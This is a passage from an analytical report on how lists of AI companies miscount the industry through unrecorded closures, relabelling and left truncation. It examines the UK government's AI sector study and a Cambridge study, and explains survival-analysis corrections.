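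With h = 12%, r = 50% and g = 20%, unrecorded closures equal 0.12/0.70, or 17.1%, of the number of active companies. If 10,000 companies are active, the list shows 11,714. A year later, 12,000 are active, 2,057 closures are unrecorded and the list shows 14,057. The list and the industry have both grown by 20%, so a constant delay in recording closures inflates the count but doesn't change its growth rate.

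The size of the error depends mainly on how fast the publisher finds closures. The excess is 26.7% if the publisher finds 25% a year and 10.9% if it finds 90%. Industry growth reduces the excess, because the closures not yet found date from years when the industry was smaller. With no growth, the 50% discovery rate would leave an excess of 24%.

The recorded closure rate is too low even when the growth rate is right. In the first year the publisher removes 857 companies from a list of 11,714, so it reports that 7.3% of companies closed. The true rate is 12%. Anyone who forecasts the industry from the published closure rate will expect companies to last much longer than they do.

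A researcher can measure the size of the error directly by checking a random sample of the listed companies. In this example, 14.6% of them are dead, so a sample of 400 would contain about 58 dead companies and estimate their share to within about 3.5 percentage points. A sample this small is enough because dead companies are common on the list, whereas missed AI companies are rare among the rejected Dutch websites.

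### When closures surge

The measured growth rate is accurate only while the rates of growth, closure and discovery stay the same. These rates are most likely to change at a turning point, when forecasters and ministers most need the count.

Suppose the industry above has a bad year. Investors pull back, births fall to 2,000, and 3,000 companies close. The publisher still discovers half of its backlog of 1,714 older closures, which is 857, and finds none of the new ones yet. In the following year closures return to 12% of the stock:

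| | Start | Bad year | Recovery year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| True closures | | 3,000 | 1,080 |
| Closures discovered | | 857 | 1,928 |
| True stock | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,920 |
| Unrecorded closures | 1,714 | 3,857 | 3,009 |
| Listed stock | 11,714 | 12,857 | 12,929 |

In the bad year the number of active companies falls by 10% while the number listed rises by almost 10%, leaving the list 43% too high. In the recovery year the number of active companies grows by 10%, but the list barely changes because the publisher is removing companies that closed the year before. Recorded closures more than double while actual closures fall by almost two thirds, so a minister relying on the published figures would mistake the recovery for a slump.

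In April 2020, the UK's Companies House paused compulsory strike-off to give businesses affected by the pandemic time to update their records. As a result, *Incorporated companies in the UK April to June 2020* shows far fewer dissolutions than usual, even though much of the economy had shut. The backlog appeared in the next release, *Incorporated Companies in the UK, July to September 2020*, which reports that the number of companies in the course of removal rose by 121,281, or 67%, in three months. Dissolutions were therefore a poor measure of business failure that spring.

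In the steady example, if a similar pause kept the publisher from discovering any closures for a year, the list would grow by 27% while the industry grew by 20%. If new software instead raised the discovery rate from 50% to 90%, the list would grow by only 14% that year, although nothing about the industry had changed. Even a short interruption can affect the data. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* for April to June 2026 warns that a five-day outage of its online services in June reduced strike-off processing. A publisher should therefore say when its method of finding closures changes, just as it should when its definition of an AI company changes.

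### When publishers delete the dead

A publisher that promptly deletes every closed company gets the current total right, but anyone who uses the list to reconstruct past totals will miss the companies that have since closed.

Suppose an industry always has 10,000 companies because 1,200 open and 1,200 close each year, and a list deletes each company that closes. After five years the list still holds 10,000 companies. If 12% of the companies of every age close each year, only 5,277 of the original 10,000 are still on it. An analyst who uses founding dates to count the companies that existed five years earlier would find only those 5,277 and conclude that the industry had grown by 89%, when it had not grown at all. If the closures had gone unrecorded instead, the list would have overstated the industry's current size. Deletion also makes start-ups seem to survive longer than they do, because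 the list contains no failures.

A list can lose its closed companies without anyone intending it. Companies House leaves dissolved companies out of its total register, and its free bulk download covers only live companies. A researcher who matches a list of AI firms to that file and drops the unmatched ones therefore removes the dissolved firms. The companies missing from VentureSource may never have been in it, but their absence has the same effect. Kaplan and Lerner found that both of the older databases indexed companies only by their latest name and kept former names haphazardly, so a renamed company could seem to vanish while a new one appeared.

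Publishers can avoid losing closed companies by keeping each one on the list with a closed status and a date. Ashraf and colleagues did something close to this when they left 478 dissolved organisations in their British data. If a publisher doesn't do this, an outsider can save a snapshot, a dated copy of the database, and compare it with a later version. If a company's status has changed from active to closed, the publisher has recorded the closure. A company that has disappeared needs a separate check, because the publisher may have deleted it after it closed, merged it with a duplicate entry or decided that it was never an AI company.

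## The British government's count, taken apart

The British AI study has come out three times with broadly the same method. The latest edition reports how many companies from the first list are still listed, a figure that most publishers leave out and that helps outsiders understand what makes up the total.

The editions count 3,170 companies in 2022, 3,713 in 2023 and 5,862 in 2024. The government web page that collects them now names the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade as the user of the research. It describes a series running from 2022 to 2025, but no edition with figures for 2025 seems to have come out by early December 2026. The 2025 may refer to the year of publication, since the 2024 edition appeared in September 2025.

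Ministers and journalists have read these totals as growth. In the UK government press release *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, ministers celebrated that the number of AI companies had at least doubled in the Midlands, Yorkshire, Wales and the North West. The national total rose by 85% in the same period, so a region that doubled was only slightly ahead of the country. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI sector balloons by 85% to 5,800 companies*, the minister's foreword also claimed that the sector had grown 150 times faster than the economy since 2022. That sentence is no longer in the foreword on the government's website. The claim may rest on gross value added (GVA), which is roughly wages plus profits. The study's estimate of AI companies' GVA rose by 219% in two years, while the British economy grew by about 1.5% after inflation. If so, the claim counts the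 output of every older company added to the list in those two years as growth in the sector.

### Who stayed, who left and who joined

The 2024 edition reports that 2,116 companies have remained in the dataset since 2022. It also gives their revenue in both years, and subtraction supplies the rest:

| | Companies | AI revenue in 2022 | AI revenue in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list in 2022 and 2024 | 2,116 | £9.2bn | £15.4bn |
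| On the 2022 list only | 1,054 | £1.4bn | unknown |
| On the 2024 list but not the 2022 list | 3,746 | | £8.5bn |
| Total for 2022 | 3,170 | £10.6bn | |
| Total for 2024 | 5,862 | | £23.9bn |

The net rise of 2,692 companies consists of 3,746 arrivals and 1,054 departures. A third of the original companies had gone within two years, about 18% a year, and almost two thirds of the companies on the 2024 list were not on the first.

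The real turnover was probably higher still, because the figures compare only the first and last lists and so leave out any company that joined in 2023 and left in 2024. But if the researchers matched companies by registration number, a company that reorganised under a new number could count as both a departure and an arrival, which would overstate turnover.

### How many arrivals were new companies

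Registration dates limit how many of the 3,746 arrivals can be new companies. In the 2024 edition, registrations peak at about 650 a year, in 2023, so at most about 1,950 companies on the list registered in 2022, 2023 and 2024 combined. At least about 1,800 of the arrivals must therefore have registered before 2022. The true number is higher, because fewer companies registered in 2022 and 2024 than in 2023.

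The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the latest annual increase. The list grew by 2,149 companies between the 2023 and 2024 editions. At most 650 of the companies added can have registered in 2024, so at least 1,500 already existed when the year began. If the list had gained only companies that registered in 2024, and had lost none, it would have grown by at most 18%, rather than the headline 58%.

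The study does not distinguish which of these older companies were discovered late and which were relabelled. The researchers also widened the definition slightly in 2024 by adding data centres, but this cannot explain much because infrastructure providers make up less than 1% of all the companies.

Foreign-owned businesses accounted for 29% of the net increase. DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023* (2024) counted 316 companies with headquarters abroad, and the next edition counted 936. The number of companies with British headquarters grew by 45%. Some of the added foreign firms may have opened their first British office in 2024, while others may have had British subsidiaries for decades and only recently been described as AI companies.

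The registration figures also changed from one edition to the next. The 2023 edition contained 329 companies registered since January 2022, 213 of them in 2022 and 116 in 2023, though the text gives the 2023 number as "more than 100". Alongside this figure, the researchers cited survey answers about finance and computing power as signs of a "more challenging start-up environment". In the 2024 edition they put registrations in 2023 at about 650, more than five times as many, and called it a record. A footnote acknowledges the revision but doesn't explain it. Anyone who had used the first figure to judge whether Britain was still founding AI companies would have reached the wrong answer.

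*3,183 'AI' companies registered in UK in first nine months of 2026* (Ingham, 2026) reports an analysis by the law firm LegalVision, which found registrations up 29%. The total is almost five times the government's figure for the whole of 2023. LegalVision presumably searched company names, since the same analysis found 250 firms that had rebranded and warned of trade mark disputes. A name search picks up new companies at once, while the government's researchers must wait for a website or accounts. It also includes companies with "AI" in their name that may never sell any, and misses AI companies with other names. The two figures therefore cannot form a single series, and the difference between them is not evidence of a boom.

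### Why the 1,054 left

A company could have left the list because it closed, a buyer absorbed it, or the researchers decided it was not an AI company. The study does not report how many companies left for each reason.

The stricter criteria of 2024 probably removed some companies whose business had not changed. The 2024 edition gives only one figure for departures. It says that revenue from dedicated AI companies rose even though about 100 of them dropped out of the 2023 dataset through "changes in status", and it refers the reader to section 2.7. In the web version, the second chapter ends at 2.6 and the table numbers skip from 2.4 to 2.6, so the publisher may have cut some text.

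Even section 2.7 would explain only some of the 1,054 departures, because the 100 companies account for at most a tenth of them. Those 100 are about 5% of the dedicated companies on the 2023 list, and some may have joined only that year. "Changes in status" could mean dissolution, liquidation or a sale, and perhaps also a move from the dedicated to the diversified group. The other departing companies were diversified, left between the first two editions, or fell outside the new criteria.

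As a rough benchmark, about a tenth of all British businesses close each year. At that rate, some 620 of the original 3,170 AI companies would have closed by 2024, leaving more than 400 departures with other causes. But AI companies may close faster, because many are young, or more slowly, because investors support them. Ashraf and colleagues marked the dissolved organisations in their data, whereas the government's totals do not record closures.

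The study's survey is not much help in estimating closures either. Only 2% of the companies that answered planned to close or sell the AI part of their business in the coming year. But a company about to fail has little reason to fill in a government questionnaire, and founders whose companies fail seldom planned to close them.

Acquired companies may not be among the 1,054 in any case. In a table of investment stages, the researchers class 5% of dedicated companies in 2024 as "exited", which to investors usually means sold or listed on a stock exchange, and the count still includes them. DeepMind, the largest dedicated AI employer on the list, has belonged to Google since 2014.

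### What became of four leading companies

The 2023 edition ranks the ten dedicated companies with the most AI staff. By the middle of 2025, three of them had been sold and a fourth had collapsed.

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, bought the Bristol chip designer Graphcore in July 2024. Graphcore kept its name and went on designing chips as a subsidiary. Visa bought Featurespace, which makes fraud detection software, late in the same year. Both businesses continued, so a correct count should still include them. The researchers name Featurespace among the firms behind the growth in dedicated revenue in 2024 and mention the sale in a footnote. But if Visa later moves the business into its existing British company, Featurespace will drop off the list of dedicated companies, and part of its revenue will be counted under a diversified one.

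Exscientia, an Oxford company that used AI to design drugs, merged into the American firm Recursion in November 2024 and gave up its name. The registered company survived the deal, so the researchers would still find it if they searched by company number. If they searched by website or brand, they would conclude that one of Britain's best-known AI companies had disappeared.

Builder.ai, which sold a service for building apps, was the second-largest dedicated employer in the table. It had raised more than $450 million from investors, including Microsoft. It entered insolvency in May 2025, after a lender seized most of its cash and the company sharply cut its earlier sales figures. It operated throughout 2024, so the total of 5,862 may rightly include it. Any edition for 2025 should remove it, but until one appears, the government's latest count of AI companies will reflect a period when Builder.ai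 was still operating.

The ten largest employers are not typical, since 70% of companies on the list have fewer than ten staff. But they show that a count barely changes even when large companies close. If four of them had closed, the total of 3,713 would have fallen by 0.1%.

### Where the extra revenue came from

The AI revenue of companies on the list rose from £10.6 billion in 2022 to £23.9 billion in 2024, an increase of £13.3 billion. Companies on the list in both years added £6.2 billion of this. Companies that joined the list added £8.5 billion, and the loss of those that left it subtracted £1.4 billion. More than half of the net increase therefore came from changes in which companies were on the list.

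Growth looks quite different depending on which companies the comparison follows:

| Companies followed | 2022 | 2024 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever was on the list that year | £10.6bn | £23.9bn | 125% |
| The 2,116 on both lists | £9.2bn | £15.4bn | 67% |
| All 3,170 original companies, if those that left earned nothing from AI in 2024 | £10.6bn | £15.4bn | 45% |

(The researchers give 68% for the second row, presumably from unrounded figures. By coincidence, total revenue also rose by 68%, but in the single year from 2023 to 2024, and a hasty reader could easily take one figure for the other.)

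The second row follows the same companies throughout, so new entrants cannot inflate it. But it leaves out every company that failed, which biases it upward. The third row adds back the companies that left and assumes they had no AI revenue, so the original group's growth must have been at least 45%, or about 21% a year. Companies that left only because of the stricter criteria probably still had some AI revenue, which would raise the figure.

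Neither row removes the effect of staff relabelling their existing work as AI. For a diversified company, the researchers use web data to estimate the share of employees who work on AI, and attribute the same share of revenue to AI. If a software firm has sales of £200 million and 50 of its 1,000 employees appear to work on AI, its estimated AI revenue is £10 million. If another 25 data analysts start describing their work as AI, the estimate rises to £15 million, even though the firm's sales haven't changed. Because the firm was on both lists, the extra £5 million would count as growth among stayers.

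This matters because diversified companies account for all of the increase. Their estimated AI revenue went from £5.4 billion to £19.0 billion in two years. The revenue of dedicated companies, which the researchers count in full, fell from £5.2 billion to £4.9 billion, while the number of such companies rose by 72%. (One table gives 2,750 diversified companies for 2024, which cannot be right. The total and the breakdown by size both imply 2,570.)

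Employment in dedicated companies also grew much more slowly than their number. It rose about 1%, from 30,247 in 2023 to 30,667 in 2024, while the list gained 1,088 dedicated companies, an increase of 49%. The average number of employees per dedicated company fell from 14 to nine. Many start-ups spend years on development before they sell much, so flat revenue doesn't prove they are in trouble.

Classifying dedicated companies is also a problem. The 2023 edition ranks Lendable among the leading dedicated companies but elsewhere calls it a peer-to-peer lending platform. Lendable may well use its own AI to decide who gets a loan, but it presumably earns its money from lending, and the study counts all of its revenue as AI revenue.

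The increases in company numbers and revenue came mostly from different groups of companies. Micro businesses, those with fewer than ten employees, accounted for 91% of the net rise in the number of companies between 2023 and 2024. All 4,114 micro businesses together had about £0.5 billion of AI revenue, roughly £120,000 each. The 320 large companies accounted for 93% of the rise in revenue. A minister who says that the sector has 58% more companies and 68% more revenue is right on both figures, but wrongly suggests that the two increases are closely connected.

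To track large companies more reliably, DSIT set up a group of 25 infrastructure providers in its 2023 edition, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, for later editions to follow. The group had 38% of all AI revenue in 2023. Its estimated AI revenue grew by about 30% in 2024, less than half the rate of the total and close to the 29% a year of the companies on both lists. These figures are still estimates and have the same weakness when staff change their job descriptions, but the group's membership stayed fixed.

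To their credit, the researchers made these calculations possible by stating their sources and definitions and publishing the revenue of the matched companies. They also warn that relabelling inflates the total. Their assurance that the headline figures are comparable between editions is harder to accept, because they changed both the criteria and the web data in 2024 but left the 2023 total at 3,713. Without a count of the 2023 companies under the 2024 rules, readers can't tell how much of the 58% increase is real.

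### The same problem in cyber security

The AI study follows the method of the government's yearly count of cyber security firms, which Perspective Economics also works on. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) lists 438 "new" firms among its key findings, bringing the total to 2,603 from 2,165 a year earlier. But 438 is exactly the difference between the two totals, so it is the net rise. It would equal the number of new firms only if none of the 2,165 had left the list during the year.

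It is very unlikely that no firms left the list. If 10% left, which is about the rate at which British businesses close, the list would have gained around 655 firms. If 18% left, the annual rate in the AI study, it would have gained about 830. An unknown share of these additions would be older companies that had started selling security products or that the researchers had only just found. The number of firms founded during the year could therefore be well above or well below the net increase of 438.

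The number of cyber security firms rose by 20% while their employment rose by 3%, so the average number of employees per firm fell from about 31 to 27. The UK government says it used the same method as in earlier years, which makes the two firm totals easier to compare, but the difference between them is not the number of firms founded.

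## Estimating survival when early failures are missing

A third of the AI companies on the British government's 2022 list had left it by 2024. This figure doesn't show how long an AI company usually lasts, because the listed companies varied in age, and those that had closed before 2022 were never on the list. Event-history analysis, which medical researchers call survival analysis, is a set of statistical methods for estimating lifetimes from incomplete records like these.

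### Survival, hazard and companies still open

Yang and Aldrich (2012) complain in *Out of sight but not out of mind* that researchers often confuse the survival function with the hazard. The survival function gives the probability that a firm lasts beyond a given age. The hazard is the rate at which firms that have reached a given age close soon afterwards. If 100 firms open, 90 are still open after one year and 78 after two, survival to age two is 78%. The hazard in the second year is 13.3%, because 12 of the 90 firms that began the year closed during it.

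The hazard changes as firms get older. Yang and Aldrich cite a study by Brüderl and colleagues of 1,849 German business founders, in which the hazard was 0.75% a month at first, rose to 1.75% in the tenth month and then declined. A database that only finds firms after their first year would miss the period when the hazard is highest.

Most studies end while many firms are still open. These firms are right-censored: their final lifetimes are unknown, but each one lasted at least as long as the researcher watched it. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard way of using this partial information, multiplies together the shares of firms that get through each age at which a closure occurs:

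S(t) = product of (1 − d/r) over all closure ages up to t

Here d is the number of firms that close at a given age, and r is the number at risk, meaning those still open and under observation just before that age. *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* applies the same formula to patients.

In an invented example of ten firms, one closes at age one, two at age two and one at age four. The other six are still open when the study ends, two each at ages three, five and six.

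| Age at closure | Firms at risk | Closures | Share that get through | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 70% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 56% |

The number at risk falls from nine to five because two firms close at age two and the records for two more end at age three. The latter two count as survivors of the first two closure ages and then leave the calculation. Excluding them entirely would put five-year survival at 50% (four of eight firms), while assuming that both reached age five would put it at 60%.

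The estimate is reliable only if the firms that drop out of the data are no more likely to close than those that stay. This is usually a fair assumption when firms drop out because the study has ended. It fails when a data provider stops updating the profiles of companies that show no recent activity. If the two three-year-old firms had closed, the true survival rate would be 40%.

### Companies that closed before the list began

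A right-censored company appears in the data with an unfinished history, whereas left truncation leaves out companies that closed before anyone began to compile the list. Yang and Aldrich found that earlier researchers often mistook truncation for a form of censoring.

Suppose 100 firms open in 2018. Of these, 60 are still open in 2022, when someone compiles a list of active firms, and 48 are still open in 2024. Someone working only from the list would calculate a six-year survival rate of 80% (48 of 60), but the true rate is 48% (48 of 100).

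The 80% is correct as the share of firms reaching age four that go on to reach age six. The standard correction, delayed entry, includes a firm in the risk set only from the age at which observation of it began. The 2018 firms therefore enter at age four, and the calculation does not estimate survival over their first four years. To get back to 48%, a researcher needs another source showing that 60% of firms reached age four, and can then multiply that 60% by the 80%.

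Younger firms on the same list are one such source. Suppose 100 firms open at the start of each year from 2018 to 2022, every year's group has the same survival pattern, and the list covers all firms open at the start of 2022. It contains 396 firms, and 88 of them close over the next two years. The table compares the Kaplan–Meier estimate with and without delayed entry.

| Year of life | Closures seen | At risk, uncorrected | At risk, delayed entry | Survival, uncorrected | Survival, delayed entry |
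|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 396 | 100 | 97% | 90% |
| Second | 24 | 386 | 180 | 91% | 78% |
| Third | 20 | 284 | 156 | 85% | 68% |
| Fourth | 16 | 196 | 136 | 78% | 60% |
| Fifth | 12 | 120 | 120 | 70% | 54% |
| Sixth | 6 | 54 | 54 | 62% | 48% |

Both estimates use the same closures, but the uncorrected one counts all 396 firms as at risk from their founding. Of these, 296 had already survived at least a year when the list was made, so they could not appear in it as first-year failures. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* calls this error "immortality bias" in medical data. *Prevalent cases in observational studies of cancer survival* explains that it also affects cancer research, where studies often recruit some patients long after their diagnosis and miss those who died sooner.

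Delayed entry recovers the whole survival curve here only because firms founded in 2022 had the same first-year hazard as firms founded in 2018. This is doubtful for AI companies. Start-ups founded in 2018 began under very different conditions from those founded in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so combining them may produce a survival curve that describes neither group.

The correction also needs enough young firms. If a list contains only three firms in their first year and two of them close, estimated survival drops to a third, and every later estimate on the curve is scaled down by the same factor. In simulations with very few early observations, *Estimating Baseline Survival Function in the Proportional Hazards Model Under Monotone Hazards* shows the corrected Kaplan–Meier estimate falling well below true survival. It is safer to start the curve at an age with plenty of firms and say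 that it describes survival from that age onward.

### How large the bias was among American start-ups

Yang and Aldrich measured the bias with a survey designed to reach businesses as early as possible. The Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics II screened 31,845 American adults from 2005, found 1,214 who were trying to start a business, and interviewed them every year until they gave up. Even so, half of the 1,100 ventures Yang and Aldrich analysed had been under way for about a year or more at the first interview.

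The data include 453 ventures that ended. The correction reduces the number of periods in which a venture is counted as at risk of ending from 9,472 to 4,983. The removed periods, 47% of the uncorrected total, are ones in which no venture in the sample could have failed. Estimated survival falls steeply until about the 40th month with the correction, but hardly changes over that time without it.

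The bias also exaggerated how much some factors help ventures survive. Among ventures with similar founders and finances, those listed by the business-information firm Dun & Bradstreet had a hazard 53% lower than the others in the corrected analysis and 61% lower in the uncorrected one. For ventures that earned enough to pay their owners a salary, the hazard was 77% lower in the corrected analysis and 86% lower in the uncorrected one. A ministry that compared grant winners with other firms on a truncated list could similarly overestimate how much its grants help firms survive.

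Official registers also miss early failures. The ventures that registered with an American government agency did so at an average age of 18 months, and those that Dun & Bradstreet listed were about 62 months old on average. A researcher who treats registration as birth misses the failures before it and understates the survivors' ages. The size of this error depends on the country, since in Sweden most founders dealt with the authorities as their first step. Many of the ventures in the American survey never became working businesses, so their failure rates would be far too high for a list of established AI companies. The starting point still matters for such a list, however. Earlier studies put five-year survival anywhere from 20% to about 70%, and Yang and Aldrich attribute part of that range to differences in when observation began.

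### Closures with uncertain dates

Researchers often know only that a firm closed between two dates, which statisticians call interval censoring. The scan-reading start-up described earlier stopped trading on 30 September 2023. If its accounts for 2022 were the last it filed and the registrar struck it off in April 2025, the records show only that it closed at some point in the 27 months between. Using the dissolution date as the closing date would overstate its life by a year and a half, and using the midpoint of the interval, in late February 2024, would overstate it by five months.

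Midpoints let researchers use the ordinary Kaplan–Meier formula, but they distort the shape of the survival curve. Suppose 100 firms open together and a yearly check finds that 20 have closed. Placing every closure at the midpoint gives survival of 100% at three months and 80% at seven. If closures came at an even pace, the true figures would be 95% and 88%. Either way, survival is 80% at the end of the year. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* similarly concludes that, for tumours found at periodic examinations, midpoints can mislead, especially early on, but may give a sound estimate for the end of the study.

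The usual alternative is the statistician Bruce Turnbull's method, which finds the survival curve that makes the observed intervals most probable. As *Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes on the Restricted Mean Survival Time* notes, it determines the curve only at the boundaries of intervals. For a database copied every January, the method therefore gives survival at each January but not in between, which is enough for most purposes.

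A list of AI companies usually has truncation and uncertain dates at once. *Simple parametric survival analysis with anonymized register data* handles the two together. For a firm that entered the data at age a and closed between ages L and R, the probability of what the researcher observed is:

(S(L) − S(R)) / S(a)

With the survival figures in the six-year table above, the probability that a firm entering at age one closes between ages two and three is (0.78 − 0.68)/0.90, or 11%. The researcher then looks for the survival curve that makes the firms' combined histories most probable. This works only if the start of each interval is based on evidence that the firm was operating, such as accounts or a working product, rather than on an "active" label in a database.

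### Charts by founding year

Left truncation also distorts a common chart that counts the companies open today by founding year. Companies that have closed are missing from every column, and the columns for earlier years are missing the most.

Suppose 300 firms open at the end of every year, and the same share of survivors closes each year, so that 45% are left after five years. A chart drawn at the end of 2024 would look like this:

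| Year founded | Firms founded | Firms on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 300 | 135 |
| 2020 | 300 | 158 |
| 2021 | 300 | 186 |
| 2022 | 300 | 218 |
| 2023 | 300 | 256 |
| 2024 | 300 | 300 |

The last column is 122% higher than the first, or about 17% growth a year, although the number of foundings never changed. Dividing each column by the share of its firms that are still open corrects the comparison. If that share is unknown, even a rough estimate is better than no correction, which amounts to assuming that no firm has closed. Late discovery of new firms lowers the counts for the most recent year or two, so a chart of this kind can climb for years and then dip at the end without any change in foundings.

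The business insurer Hiscox published such an analysis in 2025. It searched Companies House for technology companies with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in their names. *AI company registrations in UK surge 1,321% since ChatGPT launch* (Knowles, 2025) reports that monthly registrations rose 1,321% between November 2022 and April 2025, and that registrations grew 67.7% a year over five years. According to the note on method, the analysis used active companies incorporated between April 2020 and April 2025, so it left out any that had already closed.

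The published percentages are enough to estimate roughly how many companies they represent. Hiscox projected that growth at the same pace would bring up to 333 registrations in April 2026, a forecast BusinessCloud also reported. Dividing 333 by 1.677 gives about 199 for April 2025. UKTN's *Manchester leads Britain in surge of new AI companies* (2025) reports a 1,227% rise in monthly registrations since April 2020, so there were about 15 in April 2020. The 1,321% rise implies only 14 for November 2022.

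If the companies registered in April 2020 survived at the 38.4% rate that ONS found for all British businesses born in 2019, there were originally about 39. In that case, registrations rose about fivefold in five years, or 39% a year, rather than thirteenfold. At that rate, there would be about 276 registrations in April 2026, well short of 333. LegalVision's count for 2026 showed a rise of 29%.

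The boom was real, because closures could account for all of the increase only if no more than 7.5% of the April 2020 companies had survived, which is far below any plausible rate. Other counts also show rapid growth. Startups Magazine reports 425 new companies with AI in their names in the year to November 2022 and 1,284 in the following year. London Loves Tech's *Companies House data reveals tripled number of AI startups in 2023* (2023) gives 1,109 for January to October 2023, more than seven times the figure for the same months of 2019. UKTN (2024) found 441 in 2021 and 1,470 in 2023.

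These counts also suggest that the 1,321% figure starts from an unusually low base. The 425 companies in the year to November 2022 average about 35 a month, but Hiscox counted only 14 for November 2022. Closures can explain only part of that gap, because a company from that month was less than three years old when Hiscox did its analysis. Most of the rest is presumably because Hiscox counted only technology-sector companies, and some may be chance, since one month is a small sample. If 28 companies had remained from that month instead of 14, the figure would have been 611%.

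### Closures in the Cambridge study

Ashraf and colleagues have a yearly record of closures for all 4,392 organisations on their list, which the government's study lacks. They used Companies House statuses and counted companies in liquidation, administration or a voluntary arrangement as dissolved, along with those removed from the register. This slightly overcounts closures, because a company in a voluntary arrangement with its creditors often goes on trading. The method also misses some recent closures, because the register records them late.

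| Period | New registrations | Dissolutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 181 | 0 |
| 2006–2010 | 267 | 1 |
| 2010–2015 | 592 | 53 |
| 2015–2020 | 1,733 | 110 |
| 2020–2024 | 1,607 | 314 |

The period labels overlap, but the dissolutions add up to the study's total of 478, so no year is counted twice. Within the last period, dissolutions rose from 27 in 2020 to 49 in 2021, 50 in 2022, 87 in 2023 and 101 in 2024. The study puts the annual rate at 0.85% in 2020 and 2.29% in 2024, and treats the rise, together with falling registrations, as a sign of consolidation.

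The paper defines this rate in two ways, as a share of all entities ever listed and as a share of active ones. The 2.29% fits the first definition. The hazard, which uses only active entities, is slightly higher. About 3,800 entities were active at the start of 2024, so 101 dissolutions amount to 2.7%. The same calculation gives 1.0% for 2020. Both are far below the annual death rate of nearly 10% for British businesses as a whole. The list includes universities, which almost never dissolve, but there would have to be a great many of them to explain the difference.

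Truncation clearly explains the earliest figures. If registrations came at an even pace within each period, the listed organisations had existed for a combined total of about 2,100 years by the end of 2010. At the 2024 hazard, about 56 of them would have dissolved by then. The study records only one dissolution, even though the period includes the aftermath of the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis. The catalogue and website searches behind the list are recent, so a company that opened in 2003 and closed in 2006 had little chance of appearing in either. Many of the older organisations also probably took up AI long after they were founded, which they could do only because they had survived.

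It is harder to tell whether truncation also explains the rise since 2020. If the true hazard was 2.7% throughout, the study must have missed about 120 dissolutions between 2020 and 2023, most of them in the first three years. That is under 3% of the number of entities on the list. A small gap in the coverage of dead companies could therefore make a constant hazard appear to nearly triple.

Other explanations are possible. Companies House paused compulsory strike-offs in 2020, which would have lowered that year's figure. Investors became more cautious after 2021, and many companies founded in the busy years before 2020 were reaching the age at which others had failed. Researchers cannot separate these causes from truncation using the published figures. They would need the date each organisation entered the list, and could then apply delayed entry or compare companies of the same age in different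 years.

The study's keywords are weak evidence that its coverage of dissolved companies is uneven. "Artificial intelligence" appears for 369 of the 398 dissolved organisations in the keyword analysis (93%), but for only 72% of the active ones. Companies that rely on the phrase may fail more often. It may also be that dissolved companies are listed mainly when an old record explicitly calls them AI companies, whereas researchers can recognise an active company from other terms on its website.

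Dissolved organisations in the study had a median age of four years in technology and one year in London financial services. These medians exclude the 3,914 companies that are still open, which are right-censored. Many of those will last much longer, so a founder should not take four years as a company's typical lifetime.

Much of the paper concerns revenue, and survivorship affects that part too. Only 529 entities reported both revenue and staff numbers, and 451 had records complete enough to analyse. In software, IT services and finance, revenue rose with age over the first decade and then levelled off. This curve compares young companies with old ones that survived. If the weaker companies close early, average revenue will rise with age even if no individual company grows.

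### Forecasts that contradict each other

Ashraf and colleagues also forecast four series to 2030. For each series, they tried four standard statistical models that extend past patterns into the future, and chose one.

| Series | 2024 | 2030 forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entities ever listed | 4,392 | 4,651 | 4,323 to 4,979 |
| Active entities | 3,914 | 4,410 | 3,672 to 5,149 |
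| Dissolutions in the year | 101 | 316 | 226 to 407 |
| Dissolution rate | 2.29% | 2.21% | −0.17% to 4.60% |

The four series are linked by arithmetic, but they are modeled separately, so their forecasts need not be consistent. The 2030 forecasts of 4,651 total entities and 4,410 active ones imply 241 dissolved entities, but the study already had 478 in 2024. Because dissolved entities stay in the total, the total cannot fall, yet its interval extends below the 2024 figure. The interval for the dissolution rate also includes negative values.

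The forecasts also disagree about new companies. The forecast total of 4,651 allows only 259 registrations over six years, or 43 a year, compared with 219 in 2024, which was a weak year. For the active count to reach 4,410 while dissolutions climb steadily from 101 to 316, as the other forecasts predict, about 1,850 new companies would be needed, or more than 300 a year, which is faster than at present.

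The dissolution forecasts are just as far apart. If 316 of 4,410 active entities dissolved, the rate would be 7.2%, more than three times the forecast 2.21%. A rate of 2.21% would mean about 100 dissolutions in 2030, roughly the same as in 2024. Both forecasts could be right only if Britain had some 14,300 entities on the list. Ashraf and colleagues describe the combination as a stable rate applied to a larger pool of firms, but their own forecast for the pool rules this out. The abstract calls the ratio "rising", although 2.21% is slightly below the 2024 rate. In August 2026, their university posted the abstract of the version published on the Nature website. That abstract repeats both the 4,651 and the 2.21%.

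The paper tested its models on data from 2020 to 2024 but also used those years to tune their settings, so the test errors are likely to be too small. It selected ARIMA as the most accurate model for the dissolution rate, although another model, MFLES, had a lower average error on the test years (0.18 percentage points against 0.21). A bigger problem is the data that all the models learned from. The near-absence of early dissolutions and the fall in registrations in 2023 and 2024 both look at least partly like gaps in the list, and models that extend past patterns also carry those gaps into their forecasts.

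The UK government's count for 2024 is 5,862 companies, which is 26% above the Cambridge forecast of 4,651 for 2030 and above the top of the forecast's interval. The Cambridge paper cites the government figure in its introduction but does not compare it with the forecast. The gap does not refute the forecast outright, because the official list uses a wider definition. But a reader who takes 4,651 as the likely size of the British AI industry in 2030 would be expecting fewer companies than the government counted in 2024.

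The paper lists three limitations. Registration and financial data may underrepresent very young start-ups and firms that disclose little, which would tilt the results towards established companies. The keyword scores capture broad specialisms but miss differences in product maturity and intellectual property. The study covers only Britain, so it cannot show whether the patterns hold in the United States, China or the European Union. The paper does not mention companies that closed before the list was made, or the inconsistencies between the forecasts. Its proposals for future work include using venture capital records, running surveys and following firms over time. Following firms would deal with truncation directly if the researchers kept every firm in the data after it closed.

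## Telling acquisition apart from failure

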